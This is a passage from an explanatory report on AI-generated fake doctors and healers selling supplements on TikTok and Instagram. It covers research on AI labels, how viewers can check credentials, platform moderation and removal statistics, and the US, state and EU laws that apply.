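The last result would be alarming if it held for health videos, but it comes from one experiment with text. For video, *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* reports that a label made AI-generated clips seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or their intention to share or act on them. That would fit the comments under Vega's video.

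### "Made with AI" and "not a doctor"

An AI label shows viewers how a video was made, but the deception lies in the claim to medical training, which the label doesn't cover. A hospital can honestly use an avatar to explain an operation, and the German obstetrician behind "Dr. kim Bado" is a real doctor who posts AI videos. An actor in a white coat could read Vega's script without using any AI. A platform that followed its labeling rules perfectly would therefore label the hospital's and the obstetrician's videos but not the actor's. A notice that read "this person is not a doctor" would apply to Vega and the actor but not to the obstetrician.

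People can also hear that a figure is artificial and still take it for a real person, as about half the women in the Delhi experiment did.

The wording of a label makes some difference. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images, and compared labels about how an image was made with labels about its potential to mislead. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. A label that called the image manipulated had about twice the effect. The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the second experiment, adding the words "could mislead people" lowered belief by another 0.14 standard deviations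 on average.

All these effects are modest, the data are from 2023, and none of the labels read "not a doctor". A platform could test that wording by showing it to a random half of the people who see an invented doctor and comparing how many in each half click the product link.

Viewers may mistake an AI label for a warning that a post is false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people 24 posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But the labels also made them less likely to believe *true* claims with AI images. They seem to have treated a label about the image as evidence about the claim. This mistake would often lead viewers to reject a fake doctor's false claims, but it would also make them less likely to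 believe sound advice from a health service that used a labelled AI presenter.

A "not a doctor" notice would have limits too. Someone would have to check each doctor's licence. For healer personas such as "Melanskia", the notice would be true but irrelevant, and a notice saying "This person does not exist" would suit them better. Neither notice would help against a licensed doctor who gives bad advice.

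### Fakes without a label

Once labels are common, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed Instagram-style posts to people in Germany. Seeing labelled images made participants rate unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic. This increase was about one-fifth the size of the drop in authenticity ratings that labels caused for the labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports an effect in the same direction from two experiments with 11,044 people. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

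Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a label lowers a fake's apparent authenticity by 1 unit and a missing label raises it by 0.2. If platforms label a share *c* of all fakes, the average change is −*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*), which is zero when *c* is one-sixth. Below that share, labelling would make fakes look more authentic on average. At the 33 percent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, labels would still help, but the boost to unlabelled fakes would cancel about 40 percent of the benefit.

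This calculation relies on an experiment with images, and it assumes that the boost stays the same however many labels people see. The average also hides the fact that sellers who admit to using AI lose some credibility, while those who remove the provenance data gain some.

### What viewers can check

The traditional advice is to look for visual glitches. This worked on Melbourne's "Dr Garcia", who had two left arms, but it works less well on newer videos. For *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge 36 clips, half of them real. Participants were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did worst on clips that AI had generated from a written description alone. They judged 43 percent of these clips to be AI-generated, but also 36 percent of the real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

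Participants did much better with clips that AI had animated from a still image, recognising 79 percent of them as fake. Some fake experts start as stills, including the women in Harry Chang's liver video, so glitches may continue to help viewers spot fakes for a while. But these participants knew that some clips were fake and had to decide about each one, which isn't how people watch TikTok.

Glitches also seem to help people accept a warning. In each of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, most participants who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, while fewer than half mentioned the warning. People may find warnings less convincing as these defects disappear. Someone who has learned to count fingers may also take a normal hand as proof that a doctor is real. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports a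 correlation between people's overconfidence in spotting AI video and their intention to share it.

Experts quoted in The Star's *Fake AI doctors are taking over social media* suggest judging a video by its claims instead of its appearance, partly because phone screens hide small flaws. They also suggest checking whether the speaker has a medical licence. This check will stay useful longer than looking for visual flaws, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the video is.

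Checking a doctor's name in a medical register is harder than it sounds, however. "Dr. Laura Bennett", a name ChatGPT often gives doctors, is common enough that a search may well find a real doctor with that name. Registers often have no photographs, so the viewer would have to compare details such as the city and specialty. The check can't expose a deepfake of a real doctor, so it also makes sense to look for the video on the doctor's own account or the hospital's website, or to ask the hospital.

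The Star cites no trial of this advice, and neither does The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026), which recommends similar checks. It's therefore unclear how many people would follow the advice, or whether they would buy fewer supplements if they did. General lessons about deepfakes have had mixed results. Clark and Lewandowsky cite some studies in which such lessons made people less willing to share fakes or less influenced by them, and others in which people were just as easily deceived and also began to distrust real videos. Searching a register can take longer than watching the video, so few people are likely to do it for every doctor in their feed, but someone about to spend $50 is more likely to.

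The Conversation also advises looking for product links and treating any suggestion to abandon prescribed care as a serious warning sign. The second rule may be the most useful, because it works equally well for an invented doctor, a deepfake, a monk and a real doctor who is wrong. A viewer who wants to stop taking a statin after watching a video can ask a pharmacist first, without working out who or what was speaking.

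## What do TikTok and Meta do about it?

TikTok and Meta both ban impersonation and some false health claims, and both have removed fake doctors after journalists pointed them out. Their rules are clearest about copies of real people, less clear about invented doctors, and least clear about healers who never claim to be doctors.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, reproduces the company's Community Guidelines. These rules applied from September 2025 until September 24, 2026, so they were in force when Science Feedback, the Guardian and the New York Times contacted TikTok. TikTok has since replaced the text, but realistic AI content still needs a label, according to Rodrigue's *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (2026).

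### What TikTok removes and what it only stops recommending

TikTok sorts false health claims by the harm they could do. It removes those that could cause "significant harm", for example by promoting an unproven treatment that may be fatal or discouraging professional care for a life-threatening condition. Claims that could cause moderate harm, such as a false cure for the common cold, can stay up, but TikTok keeps them out of the For You feed. People can still find them through search or on the account's page. TikTok may therefore have already stopped recommending some of the videos Hallam found by searching.

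A video that tells people to replace insulin with a cinnamon drink clearly belongs in the first group, and a false cure for sore feet belongs in the second. The claim that beetroot "unclogs your arteries" is harder to place. Blocked arteries can kill, but beetroot is harmless, and an avatar can recommend it without telling anyone to avoid a doctor, so moderators could reasonably disagree about whether to remove the video.

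Other rules depend on who appears in the video. TikTok bans the use of a private person's likeness without consent, and AI content that shows a public figure endorsing a product they haven't endorsed. Adding an AI label doesn't make either acceptable. A deepfake of a real doctor selling capsules therefore breaks the rules even if all its claims about the capsules are true.

Invented doctors come under a different rule, which bans "pretending to be a fake person or organization with the goal of misleading people". As written, the rule covers both "Dr. John Valentine" and Melanskia, but it is hard to show that an operator meant to mislead. TikTok allows extra accounts for "creative expression", and an operator who labels the videos as AI can argue that the Amish woman is a fictional character. TikTok's 2025 rewrite of its rules, covered in MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI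 Misinformation*, moved away from an explicit ban on AI content that shows "fake authoritative sources". The earlier wording was more useful because a moderator could have applied it to a synthetic doctor without guessing at anyone's motives.

TikTok restricts some supplements more than others. It puts products marketed for weight loss or muscle gain in the same category as prescription drugs, and bans people from promoting them unless they are approved sellers. It doesn't list other supplements, such as moringa for sore joints. Anyone who earns a commission must turn on a setting that marks the video as advertising. If they don't, TikTok keeps the video out of the For You feed, and it can ban accounts that repeatedly break this rule.

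### Meta's narrower rules

Meta restricts or disables accounts that misrepresent their identity to deceive people, according to Maldita.es. Its health misinformation standards cover less than TikTok's. For years Meta has banned "miracle cures" that are likely to cause serious injury or death and have no legitimate medical use, such as drinking bleach. Dabbing cola on a mole doesn't meet that description, even though it could delay a cancer diagnosis.

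Meta used to rely on outside fact-checkers to identify less dangerous falsehoods, which it then showed to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead. Its advertising rules ban supplements that Meta considers unsafe, but this ban doesn't cover supplements that are safe but ineffective.

| | TikTok's main rule | Meta's main rule | Where it falls short |
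|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a real doctor | No use of a private person's likeness without consent, and no faked endorsements by public figures | No misrepresenting identity to deceive | Somebody has to recognise the doctor |
| Synthetic doctor | No posing as a fake person to mislead | Same | No real person exists to complain |
| AI healer persona | Same as for a synthetic doctor | Same | The operator can call it a character, and many of the remedies are only mildly harmful |

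### Why Paco del Campo stayed

In July 2026, VerificaRTVE asked Meta about three invented Instagram healers who sold books of home remedies. Meta removed "Sofía Salud en Casa", who had more than 240,000 followers, and "Eduardo Holístico Vida", who had more than 200,000. It left up "Paco del Campo", an AI-generated grandfather who had gained more than a million followers with 25 videos.

Polskie Radio's *Paco, Sofía and Eduardo don’t exist* (2026), an English version of the investigation, quotes a Meta spokesperson explaining that the company doesn't allow "accounts that use deceptive practices to mislead people or make misleading claims about health". Asked about Paco, the company replied that his profile "does not" breach its policies and "differs slightly" from the other two.

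Meta didn't explain the difference, but there are some plausible reasons for it. Sofía and Eduardo both advertised a discount "for 48 hours only", and Sofía's website always listed the same price. Their websites shared a postal address in Seville and an email address. They also made specific medical claims. Sofía recommended crushed ginger on the foot for knee and back pain, and Eduardo recommended rubbing pineapple on warts. Paco talked about the properties of avocados, among other things, though Sofía and Eduardo had an identical message about avocados.

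If Meta acted because of the false discount or the shared address, it was enforcing a rule against sales tricks that happened to apply to two fake healers. Paco's case is hard to reconcile with a rule against deceptive identities. In one video he talks to his "daughter" about how well his book is selling, and VerificaRTVE found no label telling viewers that neither of them exists. Meta requires uploaders to label realistic AI video, so it could at least have added a label itself.

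### What happens after a journalist writes in

The content was removed in most of the other reported cases, including the examples that the New York Times sent to TikTok and Meta. In Kaur's transcript, Meta's only defence is that it labels AI-generated content, which doesn't address whether the claims were true.

TikTok told Science Feedback that it had removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule, but the published reply doesn't include the number. It is therefore unclear what happened to any of the 18 accounts that showed invented doctors rather than copies of real ones. After TikTok gave feedback on the article, Science Feedback changed the headline from "on TikTok" to "on social media".

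These removals suggest that the companies' rules were adequate for those accounts, but that the companies had failed to find the accounts or had misjudged them. TikTok misjudged the fakes of David Taylor-Robinson when it first said they broke no rules. In Paco's case, Meta looked at the account and decided it was allowed, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

TikTok's systems may send videos with many views to human moderators for another check, which should make popular videos the easiest to catch. The two "healthvibes888" videos, with more than 14 million combined views, either never got that check or passed it. Removal may also be temporary. The Next Web reports that accounts taken down for impersonation have reappeared within the hour.

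### How an invented person gets a blue check

Maldita.es found 25 verified AI personas on Instagram, which are more awkward for Meta because it sells the verification badge as a sign of authenticity. "Baba Matryona", the Siberian village healer, promises a way to reverse high blood pressure "for good". Her profile links to an Amazon page for Jupi, a hydration powder that, according to its description, isn't intended to treat any disease.

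To get the badge, a subscriber normally sends Meta a photo of a valid identity document. The profile name must match the person's legal name, and the profile picture must show their face. An account for an invented Siberian healer should not meet any of these requirements.

However, Meta allows an exception and may verify some users by their activity across its products, including how long they have used their name and how complete their profile is. Most of the 25 personas had matching profiles on Threads and Facebook, so an operator could build the required history without showing identification. Maldita.es thinks this is a likely loophole but doesn't show that any particular account used it.

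An operator could also verify a real person and then change the name and picture, though Meta is supposed to review such changes. Or they could buy an account that already has a badge. The person behind one of the 25 accounts told Maldita.es they would sell it for no less than $30,000. The identity check isn't reliable either, since Maldita.es had previously found verified accounts that impersonated celebrities.

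Meta promises paying subscribers a badge, "search optimisation" and greater visibility on parts of its platforms, so a fake healer who subscribes may be buying a larger audience as well as a more trustworthy appearance. It is unknown how many of the 389 million views came from the added visibility.

Meta could remove most of these verification badges without deciding whether the people shown are real, because its terms limit the standard benefits of verification to "personal, non-commercial purposes" and the accounts were selling supplements and e-books. It could also quickly search its verified accounts for the hashtag "#syntheticperformer", which some operators had added to their posts.

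### What a 99 percent removal rate measures

TikTok often answers criticism by citing its proactive removal rate. *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, a dataset of the company's figures, defines this as the share of removed content that TikTok took down before any user reported it. For the third quarter of 2025, the rate was 99.3 percent overall and more than 98 percent for harmful misinformation. In the fourth quarter, the overall rate was 99.1 percent, according to the South African site IT-Online. According to a later report, apparently for the first quarter of 2026, the overall rate was 99.3 percent, and TikTok removed 94.4 percent of the content within 24 hours of posting.

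It would be natural to conclude that TikTok catches 99 percent of the bad videos, but the rate doesn't measure that. Let *A* be the number of videos TikTok removes before a report, *R* the number it removes after one, and *V* the number that break the rules, including those it never finds. Then

proactive removal rate = *A* / (*A* + *R*)

share of violating videos caught = (*A* + *R*) / *V*

Suppose people upload 10,000 fake doctor videos that break the rules. TikTok's systems find 990 of them, and user reports lead it to another 10. The proactive rate is 990 out of 1,000, or 99 percent. But TikTok has caught only 10 percent of the videos, and 9,000 are still up.

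The proactive rate can also fall when moderation improves. If TikTok's moderators handled reports more carefully and removed another 500 reported videos, total removals would rise from 1,000 to 1,500, but the proactive rate would fall from 99 to 66 percent. Wrongly rejecting a report keeps the rate higher, because the rate counts only videos that are removed.

Fake doctors probably make this measure look better than most content does. Viewers report a video when they think something is wrong with it, and someone who thanks the doctor in the comments isn't going to report him. More convincing fakes should therefore attract fewer reports.

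A better figure would be prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta already estimates it for some subjects by checking random samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent. The same method would work for medical impersonation, as long as reviewers could recognise a fake.

### The companies' case

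The companies defend themselves partly by pointing to the amount of material users upload. TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the fourth quarter of 2025, around 0.5 percent of uploads. That implies roughly 35 billion uploads, or 380 million a day. If moderators spent 30 seconds on each one, TikTok would need about 400,000 people working eight hours a day. It has thousands of safety staff, so software has to do most of the moderation. Software detected and removed 87 percent of the videos taken down that quarter.

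TikTok removes videos automatically when the violation is clear, as with nudity. Misinformation usually takes more context to judge, so the company sends it to specialised moderators who can consult earlier fact-checks. A nurse who says turmeric may slightly lower blood sugar uses many of the same words as an AI-generated doctor who says it replaces metformin, so a filter strict enough to catch every such fake would also remove some nurses' videos.

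TikTok already removes many videos by mistake. It reinstated 8.4 million in the fourth quarter, about one for every 21 it removed, and that count includes only the mistakes it admitted. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes a video that TikTok removed for "violent and criminal behaviour", although it showed a fact-checker giving advice on avoiding false claims about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok rejected Full Fact's appeal.

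Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced in a quarter. This figure has a similar weakness to TikTok's rate. It is a share of everything people posted, so it doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were wrong. If Meta removed 0.5 percent of posts, as TikTok does with videos, an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean that one removal in five was wrong, though the true share may be far lower.

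TikTok also points to its work with the World Health Organization and the NHS to provide reliable health information in the app. This is useful, particularly for people who search for a disease by name, but it is less likely to help someone who was shown a fake cardiologist while watching cooking videos.

### Who earns from a fake doctor

TikTok and Meta can both make money from the accounts they are supposed to remove. TikTok takes a percentage of sales in TikTok Shop, and both companies sell advertising. Meta also collects subscription fees from verified accounts. Amazon benefits too, since it pays its affiliates only after a sale. Soursop Bitters, a product that the verified personas promoted, sold 70,000 bottles on Amazon in June 2026, although Maldita.es couldn't tell how many of the buyers came from Instagram.

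In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain they were committing fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers when it was less certain. Meta replied that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads, and that the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud.

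The $16 billion covers every kind of scam, including fake investments, so we can't use it to estimate how much fake doctors bring in. The 95 percent threshold for bans is more informative. If Meta's systems correctly judged that each of 1,000 advertisers had a 90 percent chance of being a fraud, banning them all would stop about 900 frauds and shut out about 100 honest businesses. Under the policy Reuters described, Meta would ban none of them and charge them all more. There is an argument for protecting the honest businesses, but the policy also lets Meta keep earning money from the frauds.

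TikTok's livestream rules show that it can act firmly when its own sales are at stake. In countries with TikTok Shop, it won't recommend a livestream that sends viewers to another website to buy something. It applies the same penalty to content that promotes a false cure for the common cold.

The companies also have reasons to remove this content. TikTok says that AI spam "crowds out original creators", but an industry insider quoted in TechRadar's *TikTok says AI-generated spam ‘crowds out original creators’* suspects that the real motive is advertising revenue. If so, it could still help, since users who leave a feed full of fake doctors stop seeing its ads. But it would also give TikTok a reason to remove dull and repetitive fakes before the ones people enjoy watching.

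### Checking accounts instead of videos

In July 2026, TikTok announced a test of better detection for accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam, with medical content as one of three priorities. Judging whole accounts makes sense because a single video about beetroot may look harmless, but an account that posts the same surgeon ten times a day is easier to recognise as spam.

TikTok hasn't explained which accounts would qualify or what would happen to them, as Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026) points out. In July, TikTok said the test would begin within weeks. A Taiwanese article published on October 1, *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026), still described it as weeks away, though it may have repeated the earlier announcement. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok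 is also testing a control that lets users choose how much AI content they see, and that it announced further AI transparency measures in November. The control can filter only the AI content that TikTok has identified.

### Credentials, sellers and advertisers

Platforms could require anyone presenting themselves as a doctor to prove they are licensed. This would deal with Valentine, who has no licence, and with most deepfakes, because the uploader would need the real doctor's cooperation. It would also burden genuine health workers, especially those from countries whose registers are hard to search. Makers of fakes could drop the title and keep the white coat, or switch to grandmother characters, who already have larger audiences on Facebook. If operators could get around the new badge as easily as Meta's, it would make the remaining fakes more convincing.

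Another proposal is to hold sellers responsible for what their affiliates post. TikTok Shop and Amazon can trace a sale to the account that produced it, so they know which seller and affiliate benefited. Sellers such as Wellness Nest object that they can't watch affiliates all over the world. A more serious problem is that if one fake doctor video were enough to get a product banned, a competitor could sabotage the seller by making one for $10.

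Withholding the money from just those sales would avoid most of this. The shop would hold commissions for, say, 30 days, and if the video turned out to show a fake doctor, it would refund the buyers and pay neither the affiliate nor the seller. A saboteur could then cost a rival only the sales the fake video produced. Amazon already bars deceptive posts from earning commission, so it would mainly have to enforce its own policy. Withholding commissions would not affect people who sell e-books through their own websites or those who are paid for views.

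Vetting health advertisers before their ads run would cover some of the sellers that a shop can't reach. In some regions, TikTok already allows only approved businesses to advertise over-the-counter medicines, and it could extend that rule to supplements. Honest small companies would face delays and paperwork, and fraudulent ones could get around the checks by using new company names. But replacing an approved company takes more time and money than replacing a Facebook page, and the advertisers Reset Tech studied had used more than 22,000 pages.

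Figures from Taiwan show why it helps to act against advertisers. Between October 2025 and March 2026, TikTok removed 45,063 scam ads there after the authorities reported them, and took action against 784 advertisers. That is about 57 ads for each. The ads were for scams of all kinds, and the figures don't show how many of the advertisers came back under other names.

Of these measures, withholding commission looks the most promising, because it applies whether the video shows a copied professor, an invented surgeon or an Amish grandmother. Vetting advertisers would complement it, since many of the ads the investigations found led to websites outside TikTok Shop and Amazon. Neither measure would do much about an account like Paco's, which sells its own book through ordinary posts. To act against such accounts, Meta would have to decide that an unlabelled, invented grandfather giving health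 advice is a deceptive identity.

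## What does the law forbid, and who enforces it?

Suppose an invented doctor on TikTok says that a herbal capsule treats kidney disease. The video carries a TikTok Shop link, and the uploader earns a commission on every sale. The New York Times found an ad with much the same claim. If the capsule is an ordinary supplement, the claim is illegal in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, even if a real kidney specialist makes it. Stopping the video is harder, because the uploader, the brand, the platform and the maker of the AI tool come under different rules. This is roughly how they stand in the United States:

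| | Main rule | Who can act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | No deceptive advertising, no posing as a licensed doctor | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, medical boards | Often anonymous or abroad |
| Brand | No deceptive advertising, no selling a supplement as a treatment | The same agencies, the FDA, competitors, buyers | Can blame the uploader |
| TikTok | Immunity from most lawsuits over users' videos | Federal prosecutors, and private plaintiffs in a few situations | The immunity |
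| Maker of the AI tool | Few duties, mostly about marking and detecting AI content | State attorneys general | Didn't make the claim |

### Kidney health and kidney disease

An American seller may say that a supplement "supports kidney health", but not that it treats kidney disease. Lawyers call the permitted kind of statement a structure/function claim because it describes an effect on the body's structure or how it works. The seller must notify the FDA within 30 days of first using the claim. The label must also say that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim and that the product isn't meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

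Someone with failing kidneys could easily take "supports kidney health" as a promise of treatment, so the distinction does more to protect sellers than to inform buyers. But the disclaimer doesn't make a disease claim legal. Maldita.es examined 25 fake doctors on Instagram and found a similar notice on almost all the Amazon pages for the products they advertised. The product page can look lawful while the avatar makes the illegal claim elsewhere.

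If the FDA can connect the video to the seller, it can send a warning letter, or ask a court to seize the goods or stop the sales.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, leads enforcement of advertising law. EMARKETER repeats the Times's point that ads like these would be illegal on American television. They are illegal on TikTok too, because the ban on deceptive advertising covers every medium. The difference is that a television station usually checks an ad before showing it and knows who paid for it.

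The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the ban to people who recommend products. If an ad presents the speaker as an expert, the speaker must have the relevant expertise, which an invented doctor cannot have. Affiliates must disclose that they earn a commission. A brand can be liable for its endorsers' false claims, and under the guides it should instruct and monitor the people it pays. Wellness Nest's complaint that a small team can't watch affiliates around the world would therefore be a weak defence.

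In an older case involving a similar trick, LeadClick Media managed affiliates who advertised a weight-loss supplement through invented news sites with invented reporters. In 2016, a federal appeals court held LeadClick responsible because it knew about the fake sites, had the power to control the affiliates and took part in the deception. The court upheld an order to pay $11.9 million.

The FTC would struggle to get that money today. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency can't use its usual route to federal court to recover consumers' losses. It could still seek money after winning a case before its own administrative judge. But Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled it unconstitutional for the agency to decide false advertising cases in-house. The court reasoned that these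 cases derive from fraud law and belong in an ordinary federal court.

The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But a company can appeal an FTC order in any region where it used the disputed practice, and a TikTok ad is likely to have viewers in Texas.

When a seller breaks one of the agency's specific rules, the agency can go straight to federal court for refunds and for penalties of more than $50,000 per knowing violation. One such rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake consumer testimonials. It fits an avatar who says the capsule healed her own kidneys, but is a weaker fit for the invented doctor, because the rule is about customers and celebrities, and a doctor who only gives a professional opinion is neither.

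The FTC's impersonation rule has banned posing as a business or government agency since April 2024. The FTC also proposed banning the impersonation of individuals, including fictitious ones, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the change.

### Why TikTok and the toolmaker are hard to sue

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. It doesn't protect the person who uploads a video or a brand that helped create it. It also doesn't block federal criminal cases, but prosecutors would generally have to prove that TikTok knowingly took part in a fraud.

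Courts have allowed some lawsuits despite the immunity. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous challenge the app had recommended to her daughter, because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own speech. The same court had earlier allowed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, to sue Facebook over an ad that used her photo, because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property. A real doctor whose likeness was copied might try Hepp's argument, but the invented kidney doctor is not a real person with a likeness to protect. Courts elsewhere take a narrower view of both what counts as a platform's own speech and what the intellectual property exception covers.

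Buyers might also argue that a platform broke promises in its terms. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let Facebook users pursue such a claim over Meta's promises to act against scam ads, though a company could respond by promising less.

The maker of the AI tool is less directly involved in the sale. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. State law requires a little more. California Legislature's *SB 1050*, an analysis of a bill on AI performers, describes an existing act that requires certain AI providers to offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. Such a tool could help an investigator, but it wouldn't keep the kidney video off TikTok.

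### Humann v. Ambrosia Brands

The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a business sue over false advertising that damages its sales or reputation, even if no agency sues. *False Influencing* (2020), a law journal article, urged companies to use the act against rivals who spread deceptive claims through influencers.

Humann, which sells the beetroot supplement SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia Brands in February 2026. The suit concerns beetroot products from Ambrosia's Rosabella brand, not the brand's recalled moringa capsules. According to 404 Media, Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads that exaggerated the products' benefits. Humann also alleges in its complaint that "all or nearly all" of the doctors in them were fictitious. In one example, from June 14, 2025, an account called "poormaninla" showed a speaker in scrubs followed by a doctor in a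 white coat praising the product.

Humann says it was harmed because false claims about Rosabella undermine public confidence in other beet products, including its own SuperBeets. But a fake doctor who praises beetroot could also have increased demand for SuperBeets. Humann will probably need evidence of harm, such as customers switching brands or losing faith in the ingredient.

It does at least seem entitled to sue, since Humann and Ambrosia both sell beetroot. In *general competitor has Lanham Act standing even if it doesn’t compete*, Tushnet (2025) describes a ruling that let one supplement company sue another that made a different kind of iron, because both competed in the wider market for iron supplements.

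The fake doctors may also be easier to challenge than the health claims. Beetroot juice does lower blood pressure slightly, so the two sides could argue for months about what a capsule does, and Humann has little reason to argue that beetroot is useless because it sells beetroot products. It is simpler to establish whether a doctor exists, but Humann would still have to show that the doctors mattered to buyers.

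Ambrosia's defence is that other people made the videos. It argues in court filings that the complaint does not plausibly show that Ambrosia caused or significantly helped with what they did. This argument is mainly about whether the complaint is detailed enough. To decide that, a judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would add up to a violation.

Paying commission probably wouldn't be enough to make Ambrosia responsible, because nearly every affiliate programme does that. Coaching people to make fake doctors would be much more serious. Humann alleges that this happened in a private Discord channel. The founder's praise for a creator who teaches the method makes the allegation more plausible, but the messages themselves would be better evidence. Ambrosia's defence looks good if they contain only general advice on lighting and posting times, but not if they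 include scripts for fake surgeons.

404 Media reported no ruling in July 2026, and none seems to have become public since. The outlet said it was unclear whether a competitor could win a case like this.

Humann could also have sued the creators. In January 2026, the maker of the Meowant self-cleaning litter box sued a rival and several TikTok creators over allegedly deceptive videos, according to KJK's *TikTok Shop's First Major Review War* (2026). Suing the person who posted a video avoids the question of who induced it, but creators are harder to identify, and few could pay a large judgment.

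Even if Humann wins, people who bought Rosabella won't get their money back through this lawsuit. The main benefit for them would be an order against the ads. A brand that coaches its affiliates would also have a reason to stop, because its chat messages could be used as evidence.

### New York's $1,000 fine

No general federal law requires advertisers to disclose that a person in an ad doesn't exist. New York was the first state to require this disclosure, under a law that took effect on June 9, 2026. That law is probably why some fake healers' posts have "synthetic performer" notes.

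The New York State Senate bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performance and is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". That definition covers the kidney doctor but not a deepfake of Hilary Jones, although separate state laws protect people's likenesses. An ad with a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose it, and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

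It's less clear who has to pay. The duty falls on anyone who deals in a product, creates an ad for it and has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. When an affiliate makes an ad for a brand's capsules, the brand may not have created the ad, and the affiliate may not count as dealing in capsules. The law firm Croke Fairchild thinks the better reading puts the main responsibility on the brand, not on an agency that makes the ad (*New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). Affiliates could escape liability if courts apply the same reasoning to them, and so could a brand that never looks at their videos.

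The law also doesn't define what counts as one violation. The fine for 1,200 unlabelled ads would be nearly $6 million if each video counted separately, but $1,000 if the whole campaign counted once. The lower figure is less than a quarter of what the Chinese agency in the Times investigation spends on videos in a day.

TikTok owes nothing for showing the ad, because the law exempts the medium that carries it. An earlier draft exempted media only if they dealt with a violation within five days of written notice. Legislators dropped that condition, which was the part of the bill most likely to get videos taken down quickly.

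Only New York's attorney general can enforce the disclosure rule, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*. The office is already receiving complaints from the public. Hawaii passed a nearly identical law in July.

A label wouldn't make the kidney video legal, because the doctor's claim would still be false. Croke Fairchild makes the same point about testimonials from invented customers, which remain unlawful no matter how clearly the ad labels them.

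### California's two laws

On September 16, 2026, California adopted its own disclosure law, SB 1050 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). It applies to ads that prominently feature synthetic performers, according to Jablon and Malouf's *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (2026). A July version had no actual-knowledge requirement (ArentFox Schiff, *AI Actors, Real Penalties*). Without that requirement, a brand would find it harder to defend itself by saying it didn't know what its affiliates posted.

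Another state law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), bars the "advertising or functionality" of an AI system from using terms that imply a licensed human is giving the medical advice. The governor approved AB 489 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Each use of such a term is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession can ask a court for an injunction.

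This wording fits a chatbot better than the kidney doctor video, though it seems to ban both. The video advertises capsules, not an AI system, and viewers don't consult an AI system when they watch it, since somebody used one earlier to make it. A board could reply that the avatar gives health advice "through" AI, and the bill's history would support that reading. The official analysis, California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), quotes a Rolling Stone article about social media ads in which AI avatars pose as medical experts, so legislators evidently knew about videos like this one. Courts usually start with the text, though, so the first case against a supplement video could go either way.

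The same analysis lists laws that already applied. In California, for example, an unlicensed person who advertises that they treat the sick can face a fine or prison. A 2018 law also bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. It covers accounts that run more or less automatically, so it probably wouldn't apply to a person who uploads the videos by hand.

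### Europe's ban on doctors in supplement ads

In the European Union, the kidney video would break food law even if the doctor were real. Sellers can't claim that a food, including a supplement, prevents, treats or cures a disease, and they can make milder health claims only in wording that the EU has authorised. Regulation 1924/2006 also prohibits health claims that refer to the recommendation of an individual doctor or health professional, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that anybody used AI.

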